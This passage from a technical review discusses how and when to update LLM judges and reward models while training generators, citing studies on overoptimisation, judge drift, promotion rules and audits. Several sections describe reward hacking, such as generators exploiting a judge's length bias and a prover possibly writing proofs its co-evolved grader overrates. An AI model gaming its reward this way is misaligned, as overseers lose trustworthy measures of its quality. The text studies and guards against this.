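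A team can also update the judge less often than the generator. Sarr (2026), in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play*, tried this in a world with only 4,096 possible outputs, which made it possible to compute a generator's true quality exactly. When the judge changed after every generator update, mean quality almost stopped rising after the first round and ended at 1.59, while the judge's scores kept climbing. A frozen judge did little better, at 1.61. One judge update for every ten generator updates gave 1.91, and adding a small set of true labels at the same pace gave 1.98. With true labels, updating the judge after every ten generator updates also did better than updating it after every one or every 200. Sarr didn't test a pace slower than ten without true labels, so a slower one might do better there. The outputs weren't language and the networks were tiny, so the ratio is no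 guide for a real system.

The results of these two experiments seem to conflict on fast judge updates, but the judges learned from different information. Asghari and colleagues' reward model received new outside choices with every batch. Sarr's judge adapted to the generator's outputs with no outside correction except in the conditions that added true labels. A judge should therefore change slowly unless it has a steady supply of outside labels. Most teams have few labels, so a reasonable default is to update the generator often, the judge only at planned points, and the optimiser least of all.

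### What should trigger a new judge

The simplest approach is to update on a fixed schedule. The team can book raters in advance, and nobody can bring an update forward because this week's scores look disappointing. But the schedule doesn't depend on whether the judge needs replacing. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) repeated the fixed 50-step alternation for 1,000 steps and counted the prompts on which all the answers received the same score. The generator learns nothing from such prompts. They made up 27% to 32% of the total up to step 800 and 44% at step 1,000, and the average benchmark result rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 over the second half of the run.

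A second possible trigger is how far the generator has moved from the model whose outputs the judge learned from, usually measured as KL divergence. The team can track this continuously without labels, but a large distance doesn't prove that the judge has failed. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) used a frozen critic, a network that predicts whether an answer will turn out correct, as the reward. In the healthy runs, the critic's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones showed no significant trend over 310 steps. However, every run that used a continuous score declined later in training, as the generator exploited a remaining length bias. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a fixed judge's scores with an answer key on 25,600 of the generator's own samples, and the gap between them stayed flat throughout training. Both studies had known answers to check against, which makes judging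 easier than it is for summaries. Still, they suggest that a large distance is a reason to check the judge rather than to replace it.

A shrinking spread of scores is a more direct sign of trouble, because it leaves the optimiser less to learn from. Suppose all eight summaries of a post score 9. If they are nearly identical, the generator has become repetitive and a new judge won't help. If they differ, the judge may be missing real differences in quality. Chen and colleagues automate this distinction. When a group's scores are nearly equal, their method measures how much the answers vary in wording and in meaning. It leaves out groups that vary little in both and saves the others as examples for training better rubrics. Rubric training begins when a running average shows that groups with high, nearly equal scores have become common, and ends when the rubrics stop improving.

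With 500 generator updates per method, this method averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for the fixed alternation of Li and colleagues. Replacing the trigger with phases of random length lowered the average to 71.4. The trigger is only partly event-driven, because the method adjusts its thresholds to keep phases near 25 steps for answers and 12 for rubrics. The trigger also can't detect a judge that is confidently wrong. If half the summaries use a shortcut that the judge rewards, the scores will be well spread and the optimiser will learn the shortcut.

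The most direct trigger for updating the judge is a fall in its accuracy on fresh labels. To measure this, the team draws a random sample of the current generator's outputs, has people label them without seeing the judge's scores, and checks how often the judge agrees. The existing anchor set can't replace this sample, because an unchanged judge will give the same verdicts on the same anchors, apart from random variation. Detecting a fall can require many labels. If a judge agreed with people on 80% of an earlier sample, detecting a fall to 70% takes about 290 labels in each sample, and a fall to 75% takes about 1,090, using a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power.

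The team can monitor distance and spread continuously and pay for labels when either crosses its threshold and stays there, which avoids reacting to one odd batch. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026), which concerns ordinary prediction models, includes a persistence rule among its baselines, and its learned scheduler is penalised for the cost and frequency of updates. Labelling on a fixed schedule as well, perhaps once a quarter, can catch a judge that is wrong even though distance and spread haven't changed. A fall in the judge's accuracy on these labels justifies training a candidate judge, which has to pass its own tests before it replaces the old one.

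### What repeated judge updates can achieve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gave an early estimate of how much retraining the judge should help. The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers and called its score the gold score. This model labelled pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels to serve as judges. They then optimised a generator against each judge and tracked the gold score.

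Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where log is the natural logarithm. The constant α sets the gain per unit of distance, and β sets how quickly this gain shrinks as the generator moves away. The researchers chose the form because it fitted their data.

Now suppose the team divides the same total distance into k rounds and trains a new judge on fresh labels before each one. Each round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up the k rounds gives

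R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With α = 1, β = 0.2 and d = 10, a single round gives 10 × (1 − 0.46) ≈ 5.4. Using four rounds instead adds 10 × 0.2 × log 4 ≈ 2.8, for a total of about 8.2. Two rounds give about 6.8 and eight give about 9.6, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds about 1.4 but requires twice as many new judges.

The formula for k rounds assumes that the constants α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in successive rounds add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption. The formula must also fail for very short rounds, because it predicts unlimited gains as k grows. It does so because the original curve is infinitely steep at d = 0, where the researchers did not expect it to hold. Retraining also doesn't remove every kind of error in this model. A judge with random errors will overrate some outputs by luck, and choosing the highest scores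 favours those outputs. Gao and colleagues attribute this loss to α, which the number of rounds doesn't affect.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports an experiment with four rounds of training for a generator and its judge. The generator had 410 million parameters, the judges had 70 million or 160 million, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied preferences in place of people. In each round, the latest generator produced pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the large reward model chose between the answers in each pair. The researchers trained a new judge on these choices, then used reinforcement learning to optimise a generator for 6,000 steps. They varied three design choices and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

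- **Labels.** The judge could learn from the latest round's labels, from a sample of all rounds, or from all of them together. Using all of them worked best, especially at KL distances between 50 and 200.
- **Judges.** The optimiser could use the latest judge alone or combine it with earlier ones, by averaging their scores or weights or by taking the lowest score. With the smaller judges, combining them made little difference. With the larger ones, averaging the scores or taking the lowest came close to the results from pooling all the labels.
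- **Starting point.** Each round could start from the original generator, from the latest one, or from a blend. Starting again from the original was the most reliable. Runs that continued from the latest generator could not recover once they had overoptimised, and their mean gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

Repeated rounds reduced overoptimisation. Beyond a KL distance of about 200, the gold score fell below zero in the first round, but after four rounds it stayed positive for the methods that restarted from the original generator. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every design still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth.

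The levelling off roughly agrees with the formula, since log k also grows more slowly with each round. In the worked example, the second round adds 1.4 and the fourth adds 0.6. But the experiment didn't test the formula directly, because every round ran for the full 6,000 steps instead of covering a share of a fixed distance. The formula also applies to a generator that continues from where the last round ended, and that starting point worked least well in the experiment.

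The summariser team should keep its old labels and starting points. Gao and colleagues found that judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, so a team that spreads a small budget over many rounds and discards earlier labels may get a poor judge in every round.

### Where the judge's new labels come from

In both of those experiments, a model outside the loop chose the better output. Many recent systems have no outside model to make that choice, which changes how much a judge update can be trusted.

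Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, measured how judges age using competition-style maths problems with known answers, so the labels were beyond dispute. They compared two groups of generators. The older or smaller models solved about 25% of the problems on a single attempt, and the newer or larger ones solved about 45%. Each test item paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same generator, and the judge had to pick the correct one. They trained judges from three base models with three training methods, which gave nine combinations.

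In all nine combinations, judges trained on the weaker generators' answers were less accurate on the stronger generators' answers. This drop doesn't show that retraining would help, because a stronger generator's mistakes may be harder to spot. But when old and retrained judges assessed the same answers from the stronger generators, the retrained judge was more accurate in all nine combinations, by up to 7.6 percentage points, and it lost little or no accuracy on the older answers. For two of the three base models, training the old judge further worked nearly as well as starting afresh. Nearly all the judges were also less accurate on questions they had not seen in training, so a judge can become outdated when users ask new things, even if the generator stays the same.

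Singh and colleagues did not train any generators against these judges. *J-Zero* trained generators and a judge together in a loop of three models: a Challenger writes tasks, a Solver answers them, and a reward model judges the answers. Each round trains the Challenger for 5 steps to write tasks on which the Solver scores badly, then the Solver for 15 steps to score well on them, and finally the judge for 8 steps. The full system kept improving for ten rounds. A version with a frozen judge matched it for three rounds and then levelled off, finishing 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones. The 1.7-point gap is stronger evidence because the open-ended benchmarks themselves rely on model judges.

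The judge in this system learns from labels set by two rules about how an answer was produced, never from its own scores. One rule ranks the Solver's answer above the Challenger's, because only the Solver has been trained to answer. The other ranks an answer assembled from solved subtasks above one written in a single attempt. The researchers checked both rules with an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8. It agreed with the first rule on 88% of pairs in the first round and about 66% later. It agreed with the second on only 21% of pairs in the first round, so most of those labels were probably wrong, and agreement didn't pass 50% until the fourth round. A team that uses such rules should check each one on a small outside sample every round and leave out any that is wrong more often than right.

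*Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (Batjargal and Tomuro, 2026) gives a reason for caution. Batjargal and Tomuro trained a coding model with 3 billion parameters in two ways. One run used only unit tests as the reward. The other also trained the model to choose the better of two programs and to repair failed ones, with all training changing the same *adapter*, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model. Over six rounds, the second model's pass rate on training problems rose from 59% to 70%. Its first-attempt success rate on HumanEval, a benchmark kept out of training, fell from 79.9% to 77.4%, slightly below the untrained model's 79.6%. After five rounds, its KL divergence from the starting model was 34 times that of the model trained with unit tests alone.

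The most likely explanation is that learning to judge and repair programs interfered with writing them, because all three tasks changed the same weights. Poor labels are an unlikely cause, since most of them came from running the programs. A misleading judge can't explain the result, because the reward always came from unit tests, not the model's own verdicts. The evidence is weak, however, because each run used one random seed and the two runs' HumanEval results after five rounds differed by about four problems out of 164. Repair exercises also had twenty times the weight of comparisons, so the study provides little evidence about learning to judge on its own.

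Sharing weights between the generator and the judge doesn't always do harm, but it makes their changes harder to separate. Li et al. and Chen et al. both used one model for answers and rubrics, and both reported better benchmark results than with rubrics written by GPT-4.1. In Chen et al.'s algorithm, however, the current weights generate both the answers and the rubrics, so every step that trains the generator also changes the judge. A team that wants to keep one fixed while the other changes needs separate weights, or at least a saved copy of the fixed one.

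The labels in these studies differ in what decides which output is better, and so in how they can go wrong.

| Study | What decides which output is better | How the label can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Known answers to maths problems | The answer key contains an error |
| Batjargal and Tomuro | Unit tests | The tests miss a fault |
| Wolf and colleagues | A larger frozen model in place of people | The larger model has a bias |
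| *J-Zero* | Which model or procedure wrote the answer | The favoured procedure writes the worse answer |
| Li and colleagues | How the answer was produced, including whether it came from a later checkpoint | The generator has become worse |
| Chen and colleagues | The old rubric's ranking of the two answers | The old rubric ranked them wrongly |

The rule that later answers are better fails in the situation that a judge update is meant to correct. In the medical training run that Yang and colleagues tracked, a judge trained to prefer later answers would have learned to prefer worse ones once the stronger judge's scores began to fall. Chen and colleagues' method has a similar weakness, because it rewards a new rubric for widening the old rubric's gap between two answers and penalises it for reversing their order. This can make a correct but vague judge more precise, but it can't correct a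 judge that is wrong. A team relying on either method therefore needs some labels from outside the loop.

### Changing the optimiser

A new optimiser can make a generator look better or worse under the same judge, and can change which update schedule seems best. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier versions of their online schedule improved for a while and then collapsed. They stopped the collapse by adding a small positive constant to the generator's training signal. Without that change, a team might have concluded that judges should never be updated so often, even though the problem was in the optimiser.

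To compare generators fairly, the team has to give each the same optimisation effort. That means the same n for best-of-n sampling, the same number of candidate prompts and judge calls for prompt search, and the same number of training steps and outputs per step for reinforcement learning. Computation may still differ when these counts match. Li and colleagues gave every method 500 generator updates, but some methods used much more computation per update. Batjargal and Tomuro's combined run took more training steps than the run with unit tests alone, so they could not separate the effect of the extra tasks from that of extra training.

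KL divergence is not a fair measure of effort across different optimisers. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement. Going from 64 to 128 samples in best-of-n raises the divergence only from 3.2 to 3.9, whereas in reinforcement learning it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples it. Some changes to a generator also increase the divergence without affecting quality, while a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour. Divergence thresholds don't transfer between projects either. Wolf and colleagues' first-round generators collapsed at a divergence of about 200, while Batjargal and Tomuro saw a decline at 0.08. These two figures may not be on the same scale, since some programs average the divergence over tokens and others add it up over a whole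 answer.

When the team changes its optimiser, it should run the old one once more on the current generator's starting model, with the same judge and the same budget. Suppose the summariser won 62% of comparisons on the reference last month, and this month, with a new base model and a new optimiser, it wins 70%. The extra run shows how the new base model performs when trained with the old optimiser. If the result is 67%, the new base model accounts for 5 points of the gain and the new optimiser for 3. If it is 61%, the base model contributed nothing to the gain and may be slightly worse than the old one. One extra run is enough to connect the two periods, and the team can then retire the old optimiser.

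If the new optimiser suits the new base model especially well, the share of the gain credited to each depends on which was changed first. Training the old base model with the new optimiser would show this, but it would require another run. Random variation between runs is a more common problem. If two runs of the same recipe typically differ by 2 points, a single re-run can't establish a 3-point gain from the optimiser. The team should either repeat both runs with several seeds or report the gain as uncertain.

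## Running updates in periods with a frozen judge

The summariser team will change its judge only at planned points, but it still has to decide which candidate judge to install, what to do with the old judge's scores, and how far apart to space the changes. Iacob and colleagues' Red Queen Gödel Machine has an explicit rule for each. It improves agents by rewriting their code and prompts without changing the model weights, and it keeps the judge frozen in periods separated by checkpoints.

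### One cycle, step by step

The system keeps an archive of *workspaces*. Each one is a body of code and prompts that contains a generator, such as a paper writer, a judge, such as a paper reviewer, and an editing agent that can rewrite everything, including its own instructions. Every edit creates a new workspace, and the old one stays in the archive. A cycle has six steps:

1. The system freezes a copy of the current judge. This copy scores every writer until the next checkpoint, even though newer workspaces contain edited judges.
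2. The search creates workspaces and tests existing ones. The frozen judge accepts or rejects each writer's papers, while each workspace's own judge marks anchors with known verdicts.
3. At the checkpoint, the system computes a cautious score for every judge that has at least five anchor results.
4. A challenger replaces the current judge only if its score is strictly higher. A tie keeps the current judge.
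5. After a replacement, the system deletes every record that depended on the old judge and recalculates all totals.
6. The search resumes under the new judge and re-scores an old writer only when it selects that workspace again.

The search rules come mostly from the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an earlier system with a fixed judge. After N tests, the archive can hold about N^0.6 workspaces, so the full budget of 12,288 tests allows about 284. When the search chooses a workspace to edit, it counts the results of all of each candidate's descendants, because an edit with no immediate benefit may lead to better ones later. When it tests a workspace, it picks the role with the fewest results so far, then the task with the fewest, so that a writer and a reviewer count equally.

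Iacob and colleagues keep separate data for editing, selection and the final audit. For paper writing, they drew 300 research papers with known accept or reject decisions and put 100 in each set, half of them accepted. The editing agent sees results from the first set only. The second set supplies the anchors, and the third is not used until the search ends. Writers work from the titles and abstracts of the same papers, so no audit paper enters the search through the writing task. For one coding benchmark, they divided the data by whole code repositories rather than by task.

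Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that because the main experiments ran on hosted models, the judge stayed frozen only if the provider changed nothing.

### Promoting a judge by its lower bound

A judge that marks five out of five anchors correctly may just have been lucky, so raw accuracy is a poor basis for promotion. The system instead starts by treating every value of the judge's true accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After S correct and F incorrect verdicts, the true accuracy has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution. The promotion score is the 5% quantile of this distribution, which the true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability.

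A judge with 80 correct verdicts out of 100 has the distribution Beta(81, 21) and a score of about 0.725. A second judge with 84 correct has the distribution Beta(85, 17) and a score of about 0.769, so it would replace the first.

| Anchor results | Raw accuracy | Promotion score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.607 |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 0.725 |
| 9 of 9 | 100% | 0.741 |
| 84 of 100 | 84% | 0.769 |

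The rule stops a challenger with five correct verdicts from displacing a judge with 80 out of 100, but nine correct verdicts in a row are enough to displace it. A judge with a true accuracy of 80% has a 13% chance of getting its first nine verdicts right. Among 20 such judges, the chance that at least one does so is about 94%.

In *who evaluates the evaluator*, their plain account of the system, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) write that a challenger wins only when they are fairly sure it is better. The actual rule is weaker, because it compares two lower bounds without testing the difference between the judges. When both judges have marked 100 anchors, the one with more correct verdicts always wins, even by 81 to 80. If the challenger leads 84 to 80, the chance that it is truly more accurate is only about three in four, assuming the two sets of results are independent.

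The mathematical guarantees have similar limits. If every judge's score lies within η of its true accuracy on the anchors, the promoted judge can still be up to 2η less accurate than the one it replaced, which is ten percentage points for η = 0.05. The 95% probability also applies to each bound individually. After 11 promotions, the probability that all the bounds hold is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − 11 × 0.05 = 45%, assuming that picking the highest scorer adds no bias.

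A team with only a few candidate judges can avoid much of this uncertainty by running each one on every anchor. If the judges' verdicts don't vary between runs, the comparison on those anchors is exact. Each new judge gets at least one more anchor right than the judge it replaces, so 100 anchors allow at most 100 replacements. But the anchors are still a sample, so a one-anchor lead is weak evidence of higher accuracy on other items.

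### Deleting scores that depended on the old judge

Suppose an old summariser passed 36 of 40 tests under a lenient judge. A newer summariser has passed 7 of 10 under a stricter judge, which would pass only half of the old one's summaries. The newer summariser is better, but its recorded pass rate is 70%, while the old one's is 90%. If the team adds new results to the old ones, the old summariser will on average stay ahead until it has had more than 40 tests under the new judge. Until then, a search that favours high scorers will keep building on the worse summariser.

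To prevent this, Iacob and colleagues tag every record with the workspace, role, task and outcome, along with a list of the judges that affected the outcome and their versions. A judge can affect an outcome without scoring it. For example, if the old reviewer's decisions determined which papers a later test used, that test's results depend on the old reviewer too.

When a judge changes, the system keeps a record only if it didn't depend on that judge or already has the new version's tag. Unit test results have no judge tag, so the system always keeps them. It also always keeps candidate judges' verdicts on anchors. If there are several judges, replacing one doesn't affect the others' records. After deleting the invalid records, the system recalculates every total that used them, including lineage totals. It can keep the papers themselves, but they don't affect the search again until the new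 judge has scored them.

Deleting old scores lets a new judge change the ranking. In a control run that kept the old scores, the rankings before and after a replacement had a correlation of at least 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. With deletion, the correlation settled well below 1 in all three areas tested and did not recover as new results came in. Having fewer results per workspace should cause some reordering, but that noise should fade as results accumulate. It is less clear whether deletion produces better agents in the end. On the anchors, the final reviewer was 95.0% accurate with deletion and 92.9% without it, but both figures have margins of error of more than ten points.

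### Why checkpoints grow further apart

A judge change after c tests can invalidate up to c records, so later changes can require more reprocessing. The system therefore places its checkpoints after 1, 2, 4, 8 tests and so on. With this doubling schedule, the system reprocesses at most 2B records in a run of B tests, or 24,576 records when B is 12,288. With evenly spaced checkpoints, the total grows with the square of B.

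| Checkpoints in a run of 12,288 tests | Number | Most records reprocessed |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling, from 1 to 8,192 | 14 | 16,383 |
| Every 1,024 tests | 12 | 79,872 |
| Every 128 tests | 96 | 595,968 |
| Every test | 12,288 | 75,503,616 |

These totals are for the case where the judge changes at every checkpoint and all earlier records depend on it. The actual totals are lower because the search never returns to many of the weaker workspaces, so it never re-scores them.

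Like any fixed schedule, this one does not adjust when the judge becomes less accurate, and the last judge stays in use from test 8,192 to the end, a third of the run. A team that sees its judge's accuracy fall on fresh labels could add a checkpoint. Adding one at test 10,000 would mean reprocessing at most 10,000 more records.

### Runs with parts of the method removed

The full system also has an optional *adversarial pool*. After each replacement, the pool collects the AI-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted, and candidate reviewers earn credit for rejecting them. Iacob and colleagues ran the paper-writing search with and without this pool, deletion and judge replacement. Writers' acceptance rates come from each run's own reviewer, so only the anchor accuracies are comparable between rows.

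| Run | Writer's papers accepted | Reviewer's accuracy on anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Full mechanism | 90.1% ± 3.5 | 95.0% ± 10.3 |
| No adversarial pool | 89.5% ± 13.7 | 91.2% ± 7.4 |
| No deletion | 90.0% ± 10.7 | 92.9% ± 10.8 |
| Fixed reviewer, no pool | 100.0% ± 1.7 | 78.2% ± 4.4 |

By the end, the fixed reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers. It could no longer distinguish one writer from another, although it was wrong on more than a fifth of the anchors. This is strong evidence that a fixed judge can stop being useful. The evidence that replacement produced a more accurate judge is weaker, because the new judge's 95% interval runs from about 79% to 99% and overlaps the fixed reviewer's. The margins are half-widths of these intervals, and a margin of 10.3 points is what 19 correct verdicts out of 20 would give.

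For proof writing, the researchers used a smaller budget of 1,024 tests. The same panel of three graders marked the proofs out of 7 across runs, and the researchers compared the grades from each run's own grader with human grades on 548 other proofs. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Run | Mean proof score | Grader's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Full mechanism | 3.60 [2.55, 4.67] | 67.3% [57.6, 76.9] |
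| No adversarial pool | 3.14 [2.13, 4.20] | 58.8% [47.6, 69.8] |
| No judge replacement | 2.64 [1.74, 3.55] | 56.0% [44.7, 67.2] |
| Huxley-Gödel control, fixed judge and no pool | 3.05 [2.11, 4.04] | 65.7% [55.9, 75.1] |

The full mechanism did best on both measures, but all the intervals overlap. Replacing the judge without the pool gave about the same proof score as the fixed-judge control, and the resulting grader agreed with people less often. If the gain is real, it seems to depend on combining replacement with the pool, so these runs are not evidence for replacing the judge alone.

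University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), which announced the work, describes it as preliminary and in need of longer searches.

### When success on anchors does not carry over

A judge is promoted for its accuracy on anchors, but it then has to score new outputs. Iacob and colleagues checked whether that accuracy carried over in a search for coding agents on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. The judge was a code reviewer that could see the task and the proposed patch but not the benchmark's tests. Its anchors were patches by other models, with one patch per task that passed the tests and one that narrowly failed. The failing patches passed 91% of the individual tests on average.

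The system changed the reviewer 11 times, and the reviewer's anchor score rose from 0.03 to 0.48. The researchers also had test results for the new patches, so they could check how well each reviewer had judged them. The system used seven different reviewers after the original one. The first six accepted between 82% and 100% of the failing patches, so they gave the search almost no useful information. The sixth had raised the anchor score from 0.22 to 0.36, yet it accepted 92% of the passing patches and 92% of the failing ones.

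Only the last reviewer separated the two groups, accepting 35% of passing patches and 21% of failing ones. Some patches were easier than others, so the fairest comparison uses the 337 that both the last reviewer and an earlier one judged. On those, the last reviewer accepted 19% of failing patches, down from 85%, but only 47% of passing ones, down from 89%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on passing and failing patches, rose from 0.52 to 0.64, where guessing gives 0.50.

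This reviewer also came too late to help the search find its best coder. The search had created that coder after only three replacements, and the reviewers up to that point had accepted about 93% or more of the failing patches. The coder's seven-point lead over the fixed-judge search amounts to only two of the 28 held-out tasks, and better judging may not be the cause. One reason for doubt is that 83% of the accepted code edits changed code that the coder and the reviewer shared, or changed both roles.

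The summariser team has no such tests, but it can check a promoted judge against the fresh human labels it collects to monitor the current judge.

Anchors also limit what a better judge can learn. Iacob and colleagues write that fixed ground truth stops the judge from drifting but ties it to what that ground truth can measure. The adversarial pool is their first attempt to get past this limit. With the pool, half of a reviewer's promotion score comes from accuracy on accepted papers, a quarter from accuracy on rejected papers, and a quarter from rejecting papers in the pool. A reviewer that rejects everything scores 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the score doesn't favor blanket rejection.

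The pool addressed a bias toward AI-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed-judge search had accepted them at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones, while the reviewer trained with the pool accepted both at similar rates. But the pool-trained reviewer was only 80% accurate on held-out human papers, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced and 88% for the one from the fixed-judge search. Every accepted AI-written paper in the pool also counts as a mistake, although nobody had checked whether those papers deserved rejection.

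### No overall winner without ground truth

Coders' test results remain valid when the judge changes, so the system can directly compare coders from the first and last periods. Writers' scores all depend on a judge, so after a replacement the system can identify the best writer under the new judge but has no common scale for comparing that writer with the winner of an earlier period. The researchers had to bring in a fixed panel to show progress across periods.

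Four reviewers each judged 100 papers from every writer. On average, they accepted 38.8% of the papers by the system's writer and 21.8% of those by a writer from a fixed-judge search of similar cost. One reviewer came from the system itself, but without it the rates are 42.0% and 25.7%, so the advantage doesn't depend on that reviewer. The reviewers disagreed widely, with acceptance rates for the same writer ranging from 2% to 81%, and no human expert read the papers.

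The result for proofs depends much more on which graders are included. Three graders marked each prover's answers to 20 Olympiad problems, scoring each answer out of 7. The system's best prover averaged 4.33, and a static, hand-designed prover averaged 4.07. But one of the graders had developed alongside the system's best prover. Without that grader's scores, the system's prover averaged 4.03 and the static prover 4.08.

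The system's own grader gave full marks to 60% of its prover's answers, while the other two graders gave them to 40% and 45%. The prover may have learned to write proofs that its grader scores too highly, or the grader may have recognised correct proofs that the others missed. The system's grader agreed with human grades more often than the others did on a separate set of proofs, but this prover didn't write them. Only human marks on the disputed answers could settle which explanation is right. Either way, the standard errors on the full-panel averages were about 0.4, larger than the original lead.

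The summariser team should therefore leave the working judge and models related to it off the panel that measures progress, or at least report the result with and without them.

### An outside test without labelled anchors

*Verify by Doing* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted version of the method on tasks where agents receive no outside feedback. This version kept the frozen periods, the lower-quantile rule and the removal of outdated statistics, but replaced labelled anchors with a fixed procedure that assessed whether each judge's findings followed from the available evidence and the task's requirements. The search started afresh on every task and had only six attempts.

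On 600 office-workflow tasks, the adapted method passed 33.7%, compared with 31.8% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine with a fixed judge. On 97 banking tasks, both passed 41.2%. Standard deviations across three runs were between 1 and 2.2 points, so the gain on office tasks is uncertain. Lin and colleagues note that with six attempts, a tree search may be little more than a sequence of edits.

They used stored outputs to isolate the judge's contribution. For each office task, the initial and final judges each picked one of the same six attempts. The initial judge's choices passed 31.2% of the time and the final judge's 33.4%. The summariser team could do the same with several stored summaries of each post, if it has a trustworthy label for each summary.

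### Other rules for accepting a new judge

*DecoEvo* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) also works without labelled anchors. Its judge consists of a changing set of instructions for writing a rubric for each question and a fixed model that applies the rubric. *DecoEvo* never uses the generator's average score to decide whether new instructions are better, because that score also rises when the rubrics become easier.

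The system tests new instructions with two audits on held-out questions. In the first, an auditor checks each question's rubric for missing requirements. The second uses pairs of answers that the current rubric scores almost equally. The auditor picks the better answer before seeing the rubric, and the new rubric must score that answer higher by a set margin. The system accepts the new instructions if the result of at least one audit improves by more than a minimum amount and neither result worsens by more than a small tolerance.

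A control run without this separation used the same audits to propose changes but accepted those that raised the generator's score. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, it did worse than leaving the rubric instructions unchanged. On medical questions with GPT-4o, the final official scores were 45.3 for the audited method, 41.7 for fixed instructions and 40.3 for the control. The control's internal score was still 89.1 at the end, after its official score had peaked and begun to fall. A team that chooses whichever judge scores its current outputs highest risks the same result.

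Checking the changes on held-out questions was the most important part of the method. Without this check, scores on the medical benchmark fell by 2.4 to 2.9 points, depending on the model. *DecoEvo*'s weakness is that one underlying model answers the questions, writes the rubrics, applies them and audits them. A mistake that this model makes in every role can pass both audits, but labelled anchors might expose it.

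*DUET* (Gao, Pal and colleagues, 2026) updates the judge in odd rounds and the generator in even ones. It uses a labelled validation set only to choose the best saved versions and to decide when to stop, so a new judge doesn't have to beat the old one on labelled items before replacing it. On a benchmark of financial questions, the generator scored 96.5 with alternating updates and 95.4 when both changed in every round. The judge's agreement with the benchmark's preferences was 75.0% with alternating updates and 70.1% without them. These preferences came from the benchmark's own evaluator, not from people.

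The frozen periods in *DUET* last only until the judge's next turn, and the old scores stay in the history. *DUET* warns the updating agent in its instructions that scores from different rounds come from different judges, and tells it to compare results on the same tasks instead. This is a weaker safeguard than deleting the old scores, since the agent can overlook a written warning. Comparing results on the same tasks doesn't fully solve the problem, because the judge may have changed between two attempts.

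The method also prioritizes training tasks whose scores changed most between attempts, because a change in the generator or the judge can make a task worth revisiting.

The strict promotion rule is the safer choice for the summariser team, which has the resources for labelled anchors. Every candidate judge should mark every anchor. Pairs of summaries that the current judge scores almost equally are still worth collecting, because human labels on them show where the judge needs work. The team can also add some of these labelled pairs to the next anchor set, as long as it keeps those out of the judge's training data.

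## Testing a new judge before it replaces the old one

A candidate judge can mark more anchors correctly than the current judge and still disrupt the loop. It may score every summary a point higher, so that weaker ones reach the publishing threshold, or it may rank the summaries differently and push the optimiser in a new direction. The summariser team should check for both changes before installing the candidate, because each needs a different remedy. Zhang and Yang, who found that a newer judge scored research proposals 0.3 standard deviations higher than an older one, describe three kinds of change and propose a short audit to tell them apart.

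### Moved origin, changed order and lost resolution

Their model breaks judging into steps. The judge assesses an output x on several criteria, multiplies each assessment by a weight, adds the results and a fixed offset, and converts the total into a score:

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

Here z(x) is the list of assessments, w the list of weights, b the offset, and g a function that rises with the total. A new judge version can change w, b or g.

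Suppose the old judge scores summaries for accuracy and readability, weights the two equally, adds no offset and reports the total unchanged. The table gives its scores for five summaries, along with the scores from three possible replacements. The first adds an offset of 1. The second weights accuracy at 0.8 and readability at 0.2. The third compresses the scale by converting a total of t to 7 + 0.1 × (t − 6), then rounds the result to a whole number.

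| Summary | Accuracy | Readability | Old judge | Offset of 1 | New weights | Squeezed scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8.6 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 5.8 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6.6 | 7 |
| D | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.2 | 7 |
| E | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3.4 | 7 |

The team publishes summaries that score at least 7, so under the old judge it publishes A and B. The new judge scores every summary 1 point higher, which moves the *origin* of the scale. Four summaries now pass, but their order is the same, and raising the threshold to 8 restores the old decisions. Adding 1 to every old score makes old and new scores comparable.

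The new weights change the order. The team would now publish A and D, and B drops from second place to fourth. No formula applied to the old scores can reproduce the new order, because C and D both scored 6 under the old judge but score 6.6 and 7.2 under the new one.

The new judge's squeezed scale gives all five summaries a 7, so they all pass and the scores no longer show which are better. A formula that converts every old score to 7 would match the new judge perfectly, but it would discard the information in the old scores without adding any to the new ones.

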